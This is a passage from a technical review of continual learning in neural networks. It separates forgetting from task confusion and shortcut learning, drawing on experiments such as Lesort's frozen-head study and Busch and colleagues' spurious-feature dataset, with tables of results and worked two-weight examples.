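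The choice of remedy depends on whether a feature is misleading or only insufficient. If it is misleading, protecting the weights that use it preserves a mistake. Lesort points out that the loss on past tasks may then have to rise for a while before the network can reach a more general solution, and methods that forbid any rise would prevent this. Protecting a feature that is only insufficient does no harm, as in the four-class example, where the repaired new head works well beside the frozen old one.

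Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured how much accuracy a real network loses because of insufficient features. They trained a ResNet-32 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with replay. One version compared each picture with all the classes seen so far. The other compared each picture only with the classes in that picture's task, so its training did not reward features that separate tasks. They then froze the features of both versions and retrained the final layer on stored pictures to choose among all the classes.

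| Stored pictures | Compared with all classes | Compared within tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per class | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| All of them | 66.8% | 56.6% |

With every old picture available, leaving out the comparisons between tasks lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and by 15 with 20 tasks. Features trained only to separate classes within a task still supported 56.6% accuracy among 100 classes. A feature learned for one purpose is often useful for another, a possibility the four-class example excludes by design. Cutting the memory to 20 pictures per class reduced each version's accuracy by more than 20 points. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suspect that most of the loss comes from tasks not benefiting from one another's data.

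### Has the network forgotten anything?

Whether the network has forgotten anything depends on the measure. Picture A scores 2 for class A both before and after the network learns C and D, so its output drift, the measure Doan and colleagues use, is zero, which counts as no forgetting. But accuracy over all the classes seen so far has fallen from 100% to 50%, or to 0% for A and B if the new head has larger weights.

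But the two accuracies measure performance on different tasks, since the network first had to choose between two classes and now has to choose among four. It still gets every answer right when it only has to choose between the original two.

Lesort cites Doan and colleagues, and Farajtabar and colleagues' work on orthogonal gradient descent, for the view that forgetting consists of changes to important weights. Neither quite fits, since Doan and colleagues measure outputs and Farajtabar and colleagues protect them. Elastic weight consolidation would have been a better example. Lesort's objection still applies to both works, because the four-class network keeps its old outputs exactly yet misclassifies old pictures. Farajtabar and colleagues could not have seen such a loss in their split-digit test, where each task had its own head. They chose separate heads because every method did better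 with them than with a joint head.

Protecting more outputs can also fail. In principle, orthogonal gradient descent can protect the score of every class on the old pictures, including classes that have yet to arrive. In the four-class example, the scores for C and D would then have to stay at zero on pictures A and B. But pictures C and D are B and A with both signs reversed, so any linear score that is zero on A and B is also zero on C and D, and the network could not learn the new classes. A larger network has more room to learn them, but the example shows that keeping scores constant is the wrong requirement. The score for C on picture A may change as long as it stays below the score for A.

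In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) conclude that this kind of accuracy loss should be called task confusion rather than forgetting, since a network cannot forget a distinction it never learned. They split a classifier's loss into one part for each pair of classes. If one task contains cats and dogs and the next contains rabbits and ducks, there are six pairs. Sequential training reduces the loss only for cat–dog and rabbit–duck. The network never gets the chance to reduce it for the four pairs that span both tasks, such as cat–rabbit, and they call this task confusion. They use "forgetting" for a rise in the loss on pairs within an old task after later training.

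The untrained pairs quickly become the great majority. With 100 classes in ten equal tasks, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9%, fall within a task. The network can still classify an untrained pair correctly. In the four-class example, it tells A from D and B from C without having compared them, because x₁ happens to separate them.

Khademi Nori and Kim also prove that a network trained only to minimise the losses within tasks cannot be optimal over all classes. The proof assumes that the within-task loss and the total loss have different minima, so the theorem adds little to that assumption. The repaired head in the example also shows that one set of weights can classify correctly both within tasks and across them. Their practical advice to learn what each class looks like, instead of only the boundaries between classes, is more useful. A network that stored the average picture of each class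 and chose the nearest would get all four right, although it was never trained on the two pairs together.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues adjust the usual forgetting measure for the growing number of options. To calculate their version, cumulative forgetting, they test the network on all the classes from the first k tasks, let it choose only among those classes, and measure how much its accuracy falls as later tasks arrive. In the four-class example, cumulative forgetting is zero for the first task. These are their results, in percentage points, for the version of ResNet-32 that compared pictures with all classes.

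| Stored pictures per class | Usual measure, 10 tasks | Cumulative, 10 tasks | Usual measure, 20 tasks | Cumulative, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low accuracy in class-incremental learning. This is persuasive for networks with replay, but replay itself reduces forgetting, so the result is weak evidence about networks without it. A low cumulative forgetting figure also doesn't show that a classifier is good, because a network that confuses two tasks from the moment it learns the second never gains the accuracy that forgetting would remove.

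*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting without referring to weights or accuracy. It proposes a test in which a learner is trained on examples drawn from its own predictions. These examples contain nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions change on average, it must have lost information. An exact Bayesian learner passes this test even though its parameters change with every observation, so a change in parameters is not enough for forgetting. The four-class example shows that old-task accuracy can also fall without such a change. The paper's measure describes how prone a training method is to forget at a given moment, but it does not separate how much of an observed fall in accuracy is due to forgetting and how much to confusion.

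Hidekel and Raviv (2026) come closer to such a division in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with one shared head for all ten digits. They tested it on pictures of the old digits, first letting it choose among all ten digits and then among only the five old ones.

| Method | Correct, ten options | Called a new digit | Correct, five old options |
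|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.3% | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| Spectral regularisation | 93.5% | 0.0% | 93.5% |

Without protection, the network suffered both kinds of loss. It classified every old picture as a new digit, and even with only the old digits to choose from, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Elastic weight consolidation prevented most of the loss among the old digits but almost none of the confusion with the new ones. This resembles the four-class example with a larger new head, where the old classes keep their order but the new ones outscore them. The match is imperfect because the old outputs also drifted here. In a similar test on the same kind of data, elastic weight consolidation only about halved the squared drift of the old outputs.

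Changing the heads has a similarly large effect. On five tasks of two digits each, elastic weight consolidation averaged 19.8% accuracy with a shared head and 98.4% with separate heads. Some of that gap arises because the test with separate heads is easier (guessing scores 50%, compared with 10% for a shared head), but guessing alone cannot explain a difference of nearly 79 points.

Hidekel and Raviv's method, spectral regularisation, stores a sample of old pictures and penalises changes in the network's outputs for them. The penalty applies along the few directions in which new training is most likely to move those outputs. The outputs include scores for the new digits, so the penalty also helps to stop the network from giving old pictures high scores for new classes. Penalties on individual weights lack information about these scores. Spectral regularisation needs some of the old pictures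 to obtain this information, as replay does.

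## What do experiments with frozen weights show?

In the 2022 paper, Lesort froze the weights used for the old classes in an experiment on real pictures, with a setup much like the four-class example. Accuracy still fell considerably, so overwriting is not the only cause of forgetting.

### The frozen-head experiment

Lesort used four image datasets: CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles), CUB-200 (200 bird species), Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets. Lesort split each dataset's classes into five tasks, presented one after another. Lesort took networks already trained on other images, replaced their last layers and froze the rest, which turned the pictures into features. For CIFAR-10, the network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. For the other three datasets, Lesort averaged the results of several networks trained on ImageNet.

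Lesort trained only the new last layer, a linear head. Each task had its own head, with a softmax over only that task's classes, and training used no replay or penalty on weight changes. Lesort froze each head when its task ended, so at the end of the sequence, a picture of a bird from the first task got the same scores for that task's species as it had right after the task.

Lesort then scored the same weights with separate heads and with a single head. On CIFAR-10, each prediction has two possible classes with separate heads and ten with a single head. On CUB-200, the numbers are 40 and 200.

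Besides a poor choice of features, the larger number of options and unequal weights or biases between heads could also lower the single-head score. Lesort added a control for each of these two factors.

To control for difficulty, Lesort uses a nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the feature vectors of each class's training pictures and assigns a test picture to the class with the nearest average. The average for "car" is the same whether cars arrive with bikes or with buses, so the order of the tasks cannot make this classifier select the wrong features. Its accuracy still falls as the number of classes rises, and Lesort uses the size of that fall to estimate the added difficulty.

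The control for unequal heads is a normalised layer, which calculates the score for class i as

score = ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

where z is the picture's feature vector and θᵢ is the angle between z and the weights for class i. The length of the weight vector and the bias drop out, so a head cannot win through size alone.

Invented figures show how the comparison works.

| Classifier | Separate heads | Single head | Gap |
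|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Normalised layer | 94% | 46% | 48 points |
| Class means | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

By Lesort's reasoning, difficulty would explain about 20 points of the linear head's gap, and unequal weights would explain very little. The choice of features would explain the remaining gap of nearly 30 points.

Lesort reports the real results as bar charts and describes them in words. The linear head had a "considerable" gap, the normalised layer did about as badly, and class means had a significantly smaller gap. Lesort concludes that the heads had selected local spurious features, which work within a task but not across all tasks.

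The experiment shows that accuracy can fall substantially without any overwriting. It cannot be used to measure how much overwriting contributes to the loss in an ordinary network, because the design prevents overwriting.

### Is the difficulty control fair?

The nearest-class-mean classifier works differently from a linear head, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. If class means do worse in the separate-head test, they have less accuracy to lose. A closer control would be a linear head trained on all the classes together, using the same frozen features, and scored both ways.

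Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, jointly trained heads on frozen features but scored them only in the single-head test. A normalised layer reached 69% on CIFAR-10, 77% on Core50 (videos of 50 everyday objects) and 54% on CUB-200. Class means reached 63%, 72% and 54% on the same datasets, so the class-mean control comes close to what a jointly trained head can do with frozen features.

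On CUB-200, the ordinary linear head reached only 29% accuracy even with joint training, far below the class means. If the frozen-head experiment had the same problem, part of the linear head's gap on the bird pictures would come from how hard this layer is to train rather than from learning in sequence. This is only a possibility, because the training settings were not identical.

### Misleading features or missing comparisons?

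A larger doubt is whether local spurious features cause the part of the gap that neither control explains. Lesort infers that they do by elimination, without examining which features the heads use. This part of the gap could also arise because training never determined how the scores of one head compare with those of another.

Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class in a head changes every score in that head by the same amount, v · z. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the head's probabilities, training loss and separate-head accuracy stay the same, but the single-head answers can change. For example, suppose a picture of a car scores 5 for car and 2 for bike in one head, and 3 for bus and 1 for tram in the other. If v is added to the second head and v · z is 4, that head's scores become 7 and 5, and the network classifies the car as a bus.

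Training on buses and trams does not favour any particular v. Gradient descent moves the weights for each class by a multiple of (y − p)z, and the errors y − p add up to zero over the classes in a head, so the average of the head's weight vectors stays at its random starting value. The normalised layer limits the choice of v but does not fix it, since two sets of vectors of length 1 can still have different averages.

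A head with this problem may still be using good features. One could test this by keeping the old heads frozen and training only the new ones against stored pictures of the old classes. If accuracy recovered, as it does in the four-class example, that would mean the old heads' features were usable and only the comparisons were missing. Lesort's experiment does not include this test.

The last-layer study by Lesort and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. It separates three ways in which a last layer can lose accuracy:

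- **Weight modification:** training on new classes changes the weight vectors of old ones.
- **Interference:** the weight vector of a new class gives high scores to pictures of an old class, because the network never saw the two together.
- **Projection drift:** the layers below change, so an old picture produces a different feature vector and the old weights no longer fit it.

A frozen feature extractor rules out projection drift. Lesort and colleagues also used masking to prevent weight modification. In its strictest form, masking updates only the weights of each picture's correct class. This helped in class-incremental tests, so weight modification causes some of the forgetting even in a single layer. Masking did not help when the same classes returned in new surroundings, because the old weights need to change in that case.

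The most telling result comes from training on all the classes at once. The table shows single-head accuracy with and without masking.

| Layer | Core50 | Core50, masked | CUB-200 | CUB-200, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 76.3% | 27.3% | 28.8% | 2.2% |
| Normalised | 77.0% | 31.2% | 54.4% | 16.2% |
| Angle only | 53.9% | 63.4% | 30.0% | 33.1% |

This experiment has no sequence of tasks, so no feature is locally spurious and later training cannot overwrite anything. Masking removes only the part of each update that lowers the scores of wrong classes, yet the linear and normalised layers lose most of their accuracy (with large variation between runs on Core50). Missing comparisons between classes can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on their own. However, this test is harsher than Lesort's, in which separate heads still compare the classes within each task.

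The angle-only layer, whose score is just cos θᵢ, is the exception, probably because a weight vector trained only on pictures of its own class turns towards their average direction, so the layer behaves much like class means. This supports Khademi Nori and Kim's advice to learn what each class looks like.

### Four causes of lost accuracy

Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, list four causes of forgetting. Weight drift is the change in weights that old tasks need. Activation drift is the resulting change in the network's internal signals and outputs. Inter-task confusion is what Khademi Nori and Kim call task confusion. Task-recency bias is a tendency to choose classes from the latest task.

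Recency bias is strongest when all classes share one softmax. While the network trains on buses and trams, "car" is never the right answer, so every step lowers its score. Masana and colleagues found that restricting the softmax to the current task's classes significantly reduced forgetting when no pictures were stored.

On CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv found a gap between shared and separate heads similar to the one on handwritten digits. With a shared head, elastic weight consolidation scored about as well as a network that classifies the last of the five tasks perfectly and gets everything else wrong. With separate heads, it scored 88.4%, and forgetting was 1.2 points, compared with 16.7 without protection.

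Lesort's frozen-head experiment rules out weight drift and activation drift. It also restricts the softmax to the current task, which avoids much of the recency bias that the normalised layer is meant to correct. The layer's small effect is therefore weak evidence about networks with a shared head. The remaining explanation is inter-task confusion, a safer name for Lesort's result than "local spurious features" because it doesn't imply that the features were misleading.

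### Finding the task and finding the class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental prediction into two steps. For class j of task k,

P(class j of task k) = P(class j | task k) × P(task k)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that a separate-head test requires. The second is task-identity prediction, or working out which task a picture belongs to. A network does not have to calculate them separately, because in any softmax over all classes, P(task k) is the sum of the probabilities of that task's classes.

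In the four-class example with equal heads, picture A scores 2 for A and C and −2 for B and D. Class A has a probability of 0.98 within its own task. Each task has a total probability of 0.5, so the probability of A among all four classes is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

total loss = within-task loss + task-identity loss

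For picture A, the loss is 0.02 + 0.69 = 0.71, so nearly all of it comes from failing to identify the task. Since neither part can be negative, the total is low exactly when both parts are low. Kim and colleagues prove this formally and conclude that good within-task prediction and good task-identity prediction are necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

The result applies to any trained classifier, but it nearly restates the product rule and does not explain why a network identifies tasks poorly. Overwriting weights can damage either factor in the product.

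In the accompanying experiments, Kim and colleagues tested HAT, which uses masks to protect the units that are important for earlier tasks, and SupSup, which finds a separate sub-network for each task. Both have almost no forgetting when the task is known. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. CSI is a training method designed to help a network recognise inputs from outside its training classes.

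| Method | Task given | Task not given |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% |

HAT loses 43 points of accuracy when it has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten, although it has hardly forgotten anything. Some of that loss comes from the harder choice, but CSI recovers 22 points without making the choice easier. It does this by showing the network altered copies of its pictures, such as rotated ones, as substitutes for unfamiliar inputs.

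HAT with CSI stores no old pictures, so it never compares a class with one from another task, yet its accuracy improves greatly. This complicates the argument that missing comparisons cause the lost accuracy, because what a network learns within a single task must matter too. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training captures only some of the features of a class, and that the network may need the rest to tell that class from unfamiliar ones.

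That is close to Lesort's view, except that the features are incomplete rather than misleading. CSI also changes the training in several other ways, so we can't attribute the improvement to better features alone. Unequal heads seem to matter less here. Adjusting the scale and offset of each task's scores with a few stored pictures raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to only 65.2%.

### How large is each share?

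Several researchers have tried to divide the accuracy gap between sequential and joint training into parts. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2021) did this in steps in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, using CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | Gain | Cause assigned to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 9.5% | – | – |
| Old outputs preserved | 28.2% | 18.7 | Forgetting within tasks |
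| Last layer also retrained on all data | 47.2% | 19.0 | Mismatch between last layer and features |
| Joint training | 77.4% | 30.2 | Confusion between tasks |

The researchers trained the network to keep giving the same answers as its earlier version. By this measure, forgetting within tasks explains just over a quarter of the gap, and confusion between tasks explains nearly half.

The causes assigned to these differences are less certain than their sizes. Retraining the last layer on all the data fixes any mismatch with features that have changed, but it also lets the layer compare classes from different tasks for the first time. Lesort's heads did badly in the single-head test although their features never changed, so some of the 19 points is probably due to confusion between classes from different tasks. The last 30 points may also include other benefits of joint training, such as better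 features from learning on more data at once.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-32 that let us check this. Cutting the memory to 20 pictures per class lowered accuracy by 26 points when the features had to separate all the classes, and by almost 22 when they only had to separate classes within a task. Weaker features for telling tasks apart ("cross-task features") therefore account for only about 4 of the 26 points.

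With five stored pictures per class, training for cross-task features did slightly worse than training without them (19.1% against 20.1%). Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that cross-task features may matter less than one might think, and that better features within each task would also help a network identify the task.

This is consistent with the frozen-head result, because the two experiments withheld comparisons between tasks from different parts of the network. Lesort withheld them from the last layer, and accuracy fell considerably. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues withheld them from the layers below but let the last layer compare all the classes, and the network kept most of its accuracy. These comparisons therefore seem to matter most in the last layer.

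Even if nothing is overwritten, the layers below the last one still learn less useful features when a network is trained in stages. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) saved a frozen copy of the feature extractor after every stage. At the end, they combined the features from all the copies and trained one linear classifier on them, using all the data. This setup excludes both forgetting and missing comparisons in the last layer. It beat plain sequential training, but a network trained jointly on all the data so far did better still.

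One experiment used handwritten digits. The first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell small from large digits in noisy ones. The final test was to tell odd from even digits in noisy images. Features from joint training did better than the saved copies, although the copies had kept everything the network learned in both tasks. The network's ability to ignore noise had apparently become tied to telling small digits from large ones.

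Hess and colleagues explain the difference much as Lesort might. In their account, a network trained on one part of the data favours shortcuts that work there, and features that would work everywhere never form, so they cannot be preserved. They found the same gap when they divided a dataset into four random parts with the same classes in each. This result makes it plausible that seeing more data together helps in general. It is also a reason for caution about the shortcut explanation, because random parts of a dataset should contain few correlations that hold only in one part. The experiments also measure accuracy rather than which features the network uses.

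### Recent measurements

Freezing most of a large pretrained model reduces forgetting, and it is often practical because these models start with good features and need to change only a small share of their weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell markedly once more than 95% of the parameters were frozen. With 86.5% or 93% frozen, the models still behaved much like fully fine-tuned ones, so changes to a fairly small part of a model can evidently cause most of the forgetting.

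Identifying the task remains difficult, however. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a pretrained image model with LoRA adapters and gave each task its own head. The paper then tested the finished model with and without a label for the task each picture came from. Adding the label alone corrected about 80% of the model's errors on average across five datasets.

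The result shows that the model usually still had the information to choose correctly within a task, even though later training had changed its features. The 80% does not measure confusion alone, because fewer options would help any classifier and the test did not control for difficulty. The remaining 20% includes ordinary mistakes, so it is not a measure of forgetting.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the heads simply gave scores on different scales. They standardised each head's highest score, using the mean and spread of that score on the head's own training pictures. Accuracy changed by less than one point on every dataset. This agrees with Lesort's result with the normalised layer and suggests that no fixed correction per head would be enough.

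Features that vary little within a task offered a better explanation. They tended to raise a head's scores for pictures from other tasks, but added little to its scores for pictures from its own task or even lowered them. Training within a task does little to correct a head's response to such features. Xu and colleagues weakened that response and added two measures of how well a picture fits each task's training data. These changes raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across eight existing methods and five datasets, without retraining the models.

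A fixed correction can work much better when all classes share one head. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, studied a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a memory of 500 pictures. They write accuracy as

A = W − X

where W is the share of pictures the network gets right when told the task, and X is the share it gets right only when told. Adding the same number to all the scores of the latest task's classes leaves W unchanged, so any improvement must come from a smaller X.

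The network used DER++, a form of replay that stores old pictures with the scores the network gave them and trains the network to keep producing those scores. Deng and colleagues damaged this process in two ways. When they stopped matching the scores for classes learned after a picture was stored, accuracy fell by 14.9 points, but the added number reduced the loss to 1.8. When they shuffled the scores of the wrong classes the network already knew, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and the added number only reduced the loss to 4.0. Most of the larger loss came from recency bias, while the smaller one reflected a poorer ability to tell classes apart.

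The same correction changes how replay methods compare. ER-ACE, which alters how new and replayed pictures contribute to training, beat plain replay by 12.8 points before the correction and by only 0.3 after it. DER++ still beat plain replay by 5.7 points after the correction. Two methods can therefore show similar gains in accuracy even if one mainly balanced the scores of old and new classes and the other preserved more of what the network knew.

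## What happens when misleading correlations change from task to task?

When each task contains a different misleading correlation, a network may swap one false rule for another, or collect several, without learning what really separates the classes. Researchers call such rules shortcuts. The frozen-head experiment used ordinary pictures, so Lesort could only infer which features the heads relied on. Other experiments add a known spurious feature to the training data and later change or remove it, which shows more directly whether the network depended on it. These experiments also help test the claim that protecting old learning preserves shortcuts.

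### Coloured squares

Lesort split CIFAR-10 into two classes, transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and other animals (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). The network learned ten tasks in a row, each using the full set of training pictures. Lesort added a 2 × 2 pixel square at a random place in each picture, using one colour for transport and another for other animals, and chose two new colours for every task. The test pictures had no squares.

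After one task, a network was almost perfect on pictures with squares and close to guessing on pictures without them. Over the ten tasks it sometimes found a good solution but easily lost it again, so Lesort tested the network after every task and reported the average. When every training picture had a square, the methods averaged below 70%, while a model trained without squares reached 96.73%. Most of this gap can't be forgetting in the usual sense, because the network already failed the test after learning only one task.

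Lesort compared plain training and replay with five methods designed to find rules that hold in several environments. These invariance methods normally train on all the environments at once, so Lesort gave them stored pictures from earlier tasks. With squares in every picture, three of the five did better than both replay and plain training. These included group DRO, which concentrates on the environment where the loss is highest, and spectral decoupling, which encourages a network to keep learning new features after a few already fit the labels. The other two, including the well-known invariant risk minimisation, did poorly.

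When 75% or fewer of the pictures had squares, replay and plain training did best, even though Lesort had tuned the invariance methods more thoroughly. A likely reason is that every task then contains many pictures without squares, which the network cannot classify by the square's colour. When every picture has a square, replay brings back pictures with the old colours, but these have squares too, so the network could fit all its data by learning which colours go with transport.

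Starting from a network trained on CIFAR-100 largely solved the problem, because that network had learned to ignore small patches of colour. Lesort warns that this works only if the spurious feature is noise. If colour is misleading for some classes but useful for others, the network cannot simply ignore it.

### When joint training avoids a shortcut and sequential training does not

In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which the same correct rule holds in every task, but each task adds its own misleading correlation. Every picture shows four objects that vary in shape, size, colour and material. A picture is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, every positive picture also contains a blue object and no negative picture does. The second task uses a metal object in the same way, and the third uses a large one.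 The final test has no such correlations, so only the correct rule works.

The dataset has two versions. In the "disjoint" version, blue objects appear only in the first task, metal ones only in the second and large ones only in the third. In the "strict" version, the shortcut features of the other two tasks may appear in any picture. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy after all three tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

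| Training | First task, disjoint | Final test, disjoint | First task, strict | Final test, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 50.0% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.1% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Replay, 100 stored pictures | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| Sequential, keeping all old data | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Joint | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 95.7% |

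In the disjoint version, replay completely prevented forgetting of the first task, but the network still did no better than guessing on the final test. Joint training also failed. The rule "positive if anything is blue, metal or large" fits all the training data, so the network can fit that data without learning to recognize spheres and cubes. If material and size are random in the final test, about 99% of pictures should contain a metal or large object, so a network that follows this rule would call nearly every picture positive and score about 50%.

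The strict version rules out that shortcut, because a negative picture in the first task may contain metal or large objects. Write g for the correct rule and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three shortcuts. Any rule r that fits task t must satisfy

(g and cₜ) ⇒ r ⇒ (g or cₜ)

where ⇒ means "implies". To fit all three tasks, r must satisfy

(g and at least one shortcut) ⇒ r ⇒ (g or all three shortcuts)

Some rules other than g meet this condition, but they all must include g in some form, so they are more complicated. Joint training reached 95.7%, close to the 97.0% of a network trained on pictures without shortcuts.

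The most surprising result is that sequential training reached only 72.6% even when it kept all the old data. By the third task, this network was training on the same pictures as the jointly trained one, yet it scored 23 points lower. Missing data cannot explain the difference, so what the network learned first must have affected what it learned later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that something similar can happen within a single run of training. They study a two-layer network on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input, the shortcut, nearly always matches the answer. The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Once it classifies most examples confidently, little gradient remains for learning the correct rule. If exceptions to the shortcut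 are rare enough, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, even when it has enough data to have learned the correct rule had there been no shortcut. Preliminary evidence suggests that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule but does not forget the shortcut.

The effect of order also depends on the model. Busch and colleagues tested a second system that first lists the objects and their properties and then classifies the picture from that list. On the strict version, it reached 70.8% accuracy with joint training and 69.9% with sequential training on all the data.

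Busch and colleagues found a smaller gap on natural pictures. A network learned six ImageNet classes two at a time, starting with arctic foxes and jellyfish, and kept all the earlier pictures. It reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for joint training. They suggest that the network relied on colour, since the first two classes are mostly white and blue. They did not control for the effect of training in stages, which Hess and colleagues found can weaken a network's features even when the data are divided at random.

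### Does protection preserve a shortcut?

Lesort argues that penalties on changing important weights are counterproductive when those weights encode a spurious feature. A model with two weights shows when this is true. Each vehicle is a pair of numbers, (2 × colour, shape), where colour is 1 for blue and −1 for yellow, and shape is 1 for a car and −1 for a bike. The target equals the shape value, regardless of colour, and a positive score means "car". The model learns colour faster because the colour input is twice as large.

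The first task contains blue cars, (2, 1), and yellow bikes, (−2, −1). Training from zero moves the weights along (2, 1) until 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives (0.4, 0.2). The model then classifies blue cars and yellow bikes correctly, but a yellow car scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the model calls it a bike. It also calls a blue bike a car, so it is right on only half of the four combinations of color and vehicle.

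The second task contains only those two combinations: yellow cars (−2, 1) and blue bikes (2, −1). Plain training moves the weights along (−2, 1) until −2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and ends at (−0.24, 0.52). Orthogonal projection must also keep 2w₁ + w₂ at 1. The only weights that satisfy both equations are (0, 1), so the resulting model does not use colour.

Elastic weight consolidation can be worked out in the same way. With the mean squared error as the loss, the second derivatives for the first task are 8 and 2. Half of each goes into the penalty, so if δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the two weights, the second task minimises

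(−2δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.6)² + λ(4δ₁² + δ₂²)

The number 1.6 is the gap between a yellow car's old score, −0.6, and its target, 1. At the minimum, −2δ₁ and δ₂ are both 1.6/(2 + λ), so a yellow car's new score is

−0.6 + 3.2/(2 + λ)

This is positive only if λ is below 10/3. The table gives the scores for cars. Bikes of the opposite colour get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| Training on the second task | Weights | Blue car | Yellow car |
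|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Plain | (−0.24, 0.52) | 0.04 | 1 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (0.13, 0.73) | 1 | 0.47 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | (0.33, 0.33) | 1 | −0.33 |

With plain training, projection or the moderate penalty, the model gets all four combinations right. Only the strong penalty preserves the shortcut. It also prevents the model from learning the second task, so checking accuracy on that task would reveal the problem.

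Projection works here because it protects the model's correct answer for blue cars but lets the model reach that answer by shape instead of colour. It can even do better than plain training, which only narrowly gets blue cars right, with a score of 0.04. If colour counted three times as much as shape instead of twice, plain training would give blue cars a score of −0.44, and the model would have replaced "blue means car" with "yellow means car". Projection would still end at (0, 1).

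The outcome also depends on how strongly the new data contradict the shortcut. If the second task contained all four combinations in equal numbers, only half of its vehicles would contradict the rule "blue means car". The model would then keep misclassifying yellow cars at any λ above 5/3, half the earlier limit.

### Bias that passes between tasks

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) tested how a shortcut from one task affects others in real networks. In one experiment, they divided CIFAR-100 into tasks of ten classes and turned some of the pictures grey. In a strongly biased task, 99% of the pictures were grey in half of the classes, and 99% were in colour in the other half. In an unbiased task, half of the pictures in every class were grey.

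To measure dependence on colour, they took the test pictures a network classified correctly, switched each one between colour and grey, and measured the share it then got wrong. They trained networks on two tasks, the second of which was unbiased. With plain training, this error rate on the second task was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one. The difference was larger with every method for preventing forgetting, and it mostly grew as the method put more weight on retaining the first task.

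The result was the opposite when only the second task was biased. Dependence on colour spread back to the first task, most strongly with plain training and less with more protection. PackNet prevents this entirely because it freezes the weights used by earlier tasks, so the network's answers on the first task never change. Protection therefore helps preserve whatever the network learned first, whether a shortcut or a sound rule.

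A bias learned in one task can also persist in later ones. When only the first of ten tasks was biased, the effect was still measurable in the tenth. In a sequence of five tasks, the network relied more on colour in the unbiased last task when more of the earlier tasks had been biased. Different biases can accumulate too. Networks trained on one task in which age was correlated with gender and another in which age was correlated with smiling mostly showed both biases in a third task that had neither correlation.

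Some biases disappear without any special method. In Lee, Jung and Moon's 2023 preprint, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, plain training on photographs of faces removed the effect of the first task's gender bias.

These experiments isolate the effect of a single biased task, but in practice many tasks may be biased. So Lee and colleagues also trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with random levels of colour bias.

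| Method | Average accuracy | Wrong after colour switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20.5% | 52.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | 67.8% | 28.3% |
| Replay, 2,000 stored pictures | 67.9% | 25.6% |

Learning without forgetting trains a network to keep giving its earlier outputs on the new pictures. All three forms of protection reduced the error rate after the switch. This seems to contradict the two-task results, but the high rate for plain training probably reflects poor learning as well as bias, because a network with 20% accuracy may change its answer after almost any alteration. On eight tasks with faces, where every method was about 95% accurate, protection made the bias slightly worse. The accuracy gap between men and women was 27.0 points with plain training, 28.4 with elastic weight consolidation and 29.4 with learning without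 forgetting.

### When replay fails to cancel opposite shortcuts

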